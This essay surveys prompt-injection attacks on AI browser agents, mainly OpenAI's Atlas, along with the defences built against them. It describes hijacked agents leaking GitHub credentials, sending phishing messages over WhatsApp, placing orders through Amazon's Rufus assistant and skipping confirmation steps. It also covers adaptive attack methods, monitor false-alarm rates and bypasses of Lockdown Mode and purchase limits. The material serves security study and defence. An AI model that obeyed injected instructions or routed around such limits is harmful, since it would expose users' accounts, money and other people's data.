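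A user also cannot consent on behalf of the other people whose information is in the mailbox. If the agent forwards a client's medical letter or a colleague's salary details, the person harmed may never have heard of Atlas. This is the strongest reason to think a warning alone was not enough, though it is a better argument for tighter limits on account access than for withholding the whole browser.

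### Where the sides really part

One disagreement is about whether training can withstand adaptive attackers, and Willison's view on this has shifted slightly. In June 2026 he discussed a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant, trying to make it reveal a secret, and all failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, real attacks would probably succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. Willison accepted that training now appears to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

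Opus 5's perfect score in Anthropic's browser tests came with two extra safeguards switched on, one scanning incoming content for hidden instructions and the other blocking dangerous actions. The Decoder reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without them. This supports both Stuckey's faith in overlapping protections and Bargury's doubts about relying on the model alone. Schneier takes a middle position. He argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

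The sides also disagree about how much of the security burden users can handle. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for an automated alternative, and approving code differs from watching a browser, but the result counts against any defence that depends on people checking each step. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for having an agent. Futurism's *Agent Grift* describes one that took ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart. Stuckey's advice to stay logged out is more realistic, since users make one decision before the task starts and don't have to stay vigilant afterwards.

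The last disagreement is over who should bear the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, users of ChatGPT agent were responsible for exposed data. Gal wants regulators to define who is liable when someone manipulates an agent. Card fraud rules are a possible model. In many countries banks must refund most unauthorised payments, which gives them a reason to keep fraud low without requiring every customer to be an expert. This would be harder to apply to agents, because the request comes from the user's own session and a court might struggle to tell an injection from a careless instruction. But OpenAI can see attacks across all its users and change the agent for everyone, while a single user can do little more than restrict the agent's access.

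## How the defences held up in tests

Outsiders had begun to measure how often attacks get through before Atlas existed. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, attacked ChatGPT agent, the product behind Atlas's agent mode. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new software flaws that at first looked useless because other protections kept an attacker from exploiting them. The team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent. The full attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

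OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, which is impressively fast. But the attack needed ordinary bugs as well as a successful prompt injection, so fixing the bugs would have been enough to stop it. OpenAI does not report that the fix made the model itself harder to hijack.

The email about restructuring materials worked on ChatGPT half the time without exploiting a bug that could be repaired. That success rate applies to a single user request, which asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might help. Stuckey warned against giving such broad instructions.

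### Demonstrations against Atlas

Researchers began fooling Atlas within days of its release. Futurism described a demonstration in which planted text made it print the words "Trust No AI". Axios reported that SquareX, a browser security company, had tricked it into visiting a disguised malicious site. NeuralTrust, another security firm, found that when Atlas could not make sense of text that looked like a web address, it could treat the text as a request from the user. Futurism reported that an attacker might use this to make the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive. NeuralTrust's remedy was a strict rule in ordinary software to refuse to open ambiguous addresses.

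Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible. They don't tell users how likely it is, because researchers rarely publish the attempts that failed.

In April 2026 a University of Washington team presented a study of the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps websites apart, in seven AI browsers. The team successfully attacked Atlas, getting one website to obtain information from another on the same page, and found the conditions for similar attacks in three other browsers. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser they tested and also the least capable. OpenAI declined the team's report. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior authors, concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public". The researchers had no security product to sell, but gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work.

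Two months later LayerX, a security company, persuaded six browser agents that they were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that all six, including Atlas, then copied login credentials, in this case a harmless test file, from the user's GitHub account and sent them to the attacker. None of them treated this as a violation of its rules. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, that Anthropic's attempted fix failed and that Perplexity closed the report without acting.

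Zenity, Bargury's company, showed the most damaging attacks in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. In Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas*, a user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment the attacker left under the post diverts the agent. In one attack, Atlas sent phishing messages to all of the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it filled an Amazon cart, changed the delivery address to the attacker's and got the order placed on the victim's card.

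Zenity nevertheless called Atlas the most hardened AI browser it had tested. Antipov (2026), in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину*, a Russian news report, also reports Bargury as saying that Atlas had the most barriers, and adds that products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were more vulnerable. Atlas checked pages for malicious content, filtered for injections, judged whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site and asked for confirmation before sending a message. But all four defences depended on an AI model's judgement, and Zenity got past them all, partly by making the same false story more convincing. One would expect this if the layers in a defence in depth don't fail independently. Atlas recognised WhatsApp as a sensitive site and displayed a red warning while it sent the messages.

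Zenity reported the attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI announced its retrained agent. Zenity doesn't say whether it ran the attacks before or after that update. In February OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks". Zenity writes that there is no patch, because the weakness comes from what a browser agent is meant to do, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls the findings unpatched. But Antipov reports that OpenAI confirmed it later strengthened Atlas and extended the same measures to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI could have made these attacks harder without preventing all attacks of this kind. Zenity reports no retest that would show how much harder they became.

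LayerX and Zenity both sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming results, and they choose which results to publish. This is a good reason to discount their language and general conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt the attacks themselves, since OpenAI fixed one and acknowledged the other.

### Newer models and the attackers in the tests

Later models resist prompt injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a model released in September 2026, after Atlas had closed, with its predecessor. The percentages below show how many attacks succeeded.

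| Test | Attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | A fixed set of 1,810 attacks from earlier in 2026 | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Planted message board | Messages OpenAI wrote to tempt the agent | 52% | 0% |

How reassuring these figures are depends on the attacker. Astra had already been trained against GPT-Red. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside, but they were a fixed set that nobody adapted to Astra's responses. Even so, with safeguards on, about one time in twelve at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded.

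OpenAI built the message board to study how agents respond to messages from other agents. It filled the board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access, and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, although it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. A model can therefore do very well on one test and badly on another that its developers haven't prepared it for. Astra's zero is encouraging, but Astra could also do badly on a test like that, despite its score of 0.21%.

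In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attackers more directly. They started with injections found on real websites and tried them on seven AI models, each working as an agent in a simulated environment. When an attack failed, another model studied what the agent had done and a third rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks and the adapted ones on 65%. Against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted the adapted injections best, the success rate rose from about 2% to 31%.

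It was easier to corrupt an agent's answer than to make the agent act. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 81% of the time when they aimed only to change the answer, and 29% of the time when they had to change something in an application. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which competes with OpenAI in AI browsers. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 without the protections that OpenAI puts around its products, and they didn't run the adaptive attack on Astra. The study is therefore a poor guide to the current risk in ChatGPT, but it does show that a low score against fixed attacks can mean very little.

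Chen and colleagues also found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when asked separately to classify the page. This suggests that a separate monitor that only looks for attacks could be useful, although monitors raise false alarms. Astra, the most accurate of the general models at this task, wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. A small detector that the researchers trained for the purpose wrongly flagged only 1% to 7% of clean pages, depending on their format.

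### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

In March 2026, OpenAI's staff compared the model to a customer service worker with a cap on refunds and wrote that defence "cannot rely only on filtering inputs". GPT-Red showed what can happen without a cap. TechRepublic reports that it attacked Vendy, an AI agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office, and got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. A minimum price enforced by the machine's ordinary software would have prevented this, however persuasive the attacker was.

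To decide where such limits belong, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both, so if either is missing it fails, even if the model is completely fooled. In the tax-document example, the source is the inbox, where anyone can leave a message, and the sink is the agent's ability to send email. An agent that reads the web will always have sources, so OpenAI has concentrated on the sinks.

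One sink is the ability to open a web address, because an agent can leak a secret by requesting an address that contains it, as the Fellou attack showed. OpenAI built Safe Url to prevent this. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how it works. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. Before the agent opens an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the record. If it is, the address probably doesn't contain the user's private data, because it existed independently of the user. If it isn't, the system either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide.

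OpenAI rejected the simpler method of allowing only well-known sites. A trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Safe Url covered navigation in Atlas, and it would probably have stopped the Fellou attack. OpenAI says Safe Url protects only against leaks through the address itself. It could not have stopped Zenity's phishing messages, because the agent typed those into WhatsApp's own website, whose address is public. The agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before sending messages, but Zenity had got it to skip that step.

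Atlas had a hard limit on purchases. Zenity's researchers spent a couple of days trying to make the agent press Amazon's final purchase button and failed. They then had the agent ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the order, and Rufus did. The limit worked as OpenAI had written it, but it covered only the button, not other ways of spending the user's money. Covering every route to a purchase is much harder on the open web, where any shop can add an assistant that takes orders in plain English.

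Lockdown Mode avoids this difficulty by removing capabilities. With the setting on, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, though the copies may still contain injections. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers later found a bypass, which OpenAI patched on 18 September. The bypass fits Bargury's account of how hard limits fail.

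However, Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode, so it protects only people who can do without a browser agent. For users who leave Lockdown Mode off, OpenAI put an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, and promised to remove each label once it judges that the risk has fallen enough.

OpenAI has therefore accepted Bargury's principle and applied it to some of its defences. Safe Url is on by default, and a model tricked by an injection can't override it. But Atlas still relied on soft boundaries to control messages sent from the user's accounts, and the most comprehensive hard limits applied only when the agent was switched off.

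Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a system that labels everything an agent reads with the website it came from, and keeps those labels attached as the agent processes the information. When the agent tries to enter information from one site into another, software stops it and asks the user. The researchers added this system to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and violations of the same-origin policy fell to zero on their own benchmark. The browser ran 2% to 6% slower and completed ordinary tasks about as well as before.

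In principle, such a check could have interrupted both of Zenity's attacks, because the agent carried text from the attacker's site into WhatsApp and Amazon. It would not catch the tax-document attack, in which the agent reads the attacker's email, finds the documents and sends them without leaving the mailbox. The check also relies on the user to refuse when asked.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

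All of the results above come from attacks that researchers staged, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) looked for injections that other people had put on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude false positives such as articles about prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Searching two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages.

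Many of these were not malicious. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to expose visiting bots, and some 1,500 to manipulate reputations, for example by telling an AI to treat the page as the authority on its subject. The most common type was a request for random numbers. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written roughly 81% of the injections. Only 220, or under 2%, came from comments and similar posts by users, which is where Zenity's attacks began.

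An injection found on a page may never have worked on anyone. To estimate how well such injections might work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing them, in 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, a rate seen in smaller models reading plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

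The study probably misses the most dangerous attacks, because a search for stock phrases finds crude injections more easily than a polished business email, and a public archive excludes private inboxes. Chen and colleagues instead collected suspicious pages that a real browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. AI models judged that about 58,000 of them contained a genuine attempt to divert the agent. So agents do meet injections in ordinary use, although nearly all of those the researchers replayed failed unless adapted.

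Because injections are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, a detector that wrongly flags 1.35% of clean pages, the best rate Chen and colleagues achieved, would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every real attack. Agents don't visit pages at random, so the true ratio could be very different. But a product that stopped for every alarm would still annoy users with many false ones before it stopped a real attack.

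Neither study counts victims. OpenAI is better placed to do so. It said in its March statement that the attacks it sees mostly try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses, but it gave no numbers. OpenAI may also not know about some successful attacks, because a document stolen through the owner's own session looks like one the owner sent. The victim may notice the loss much later and never connect it to the agent.
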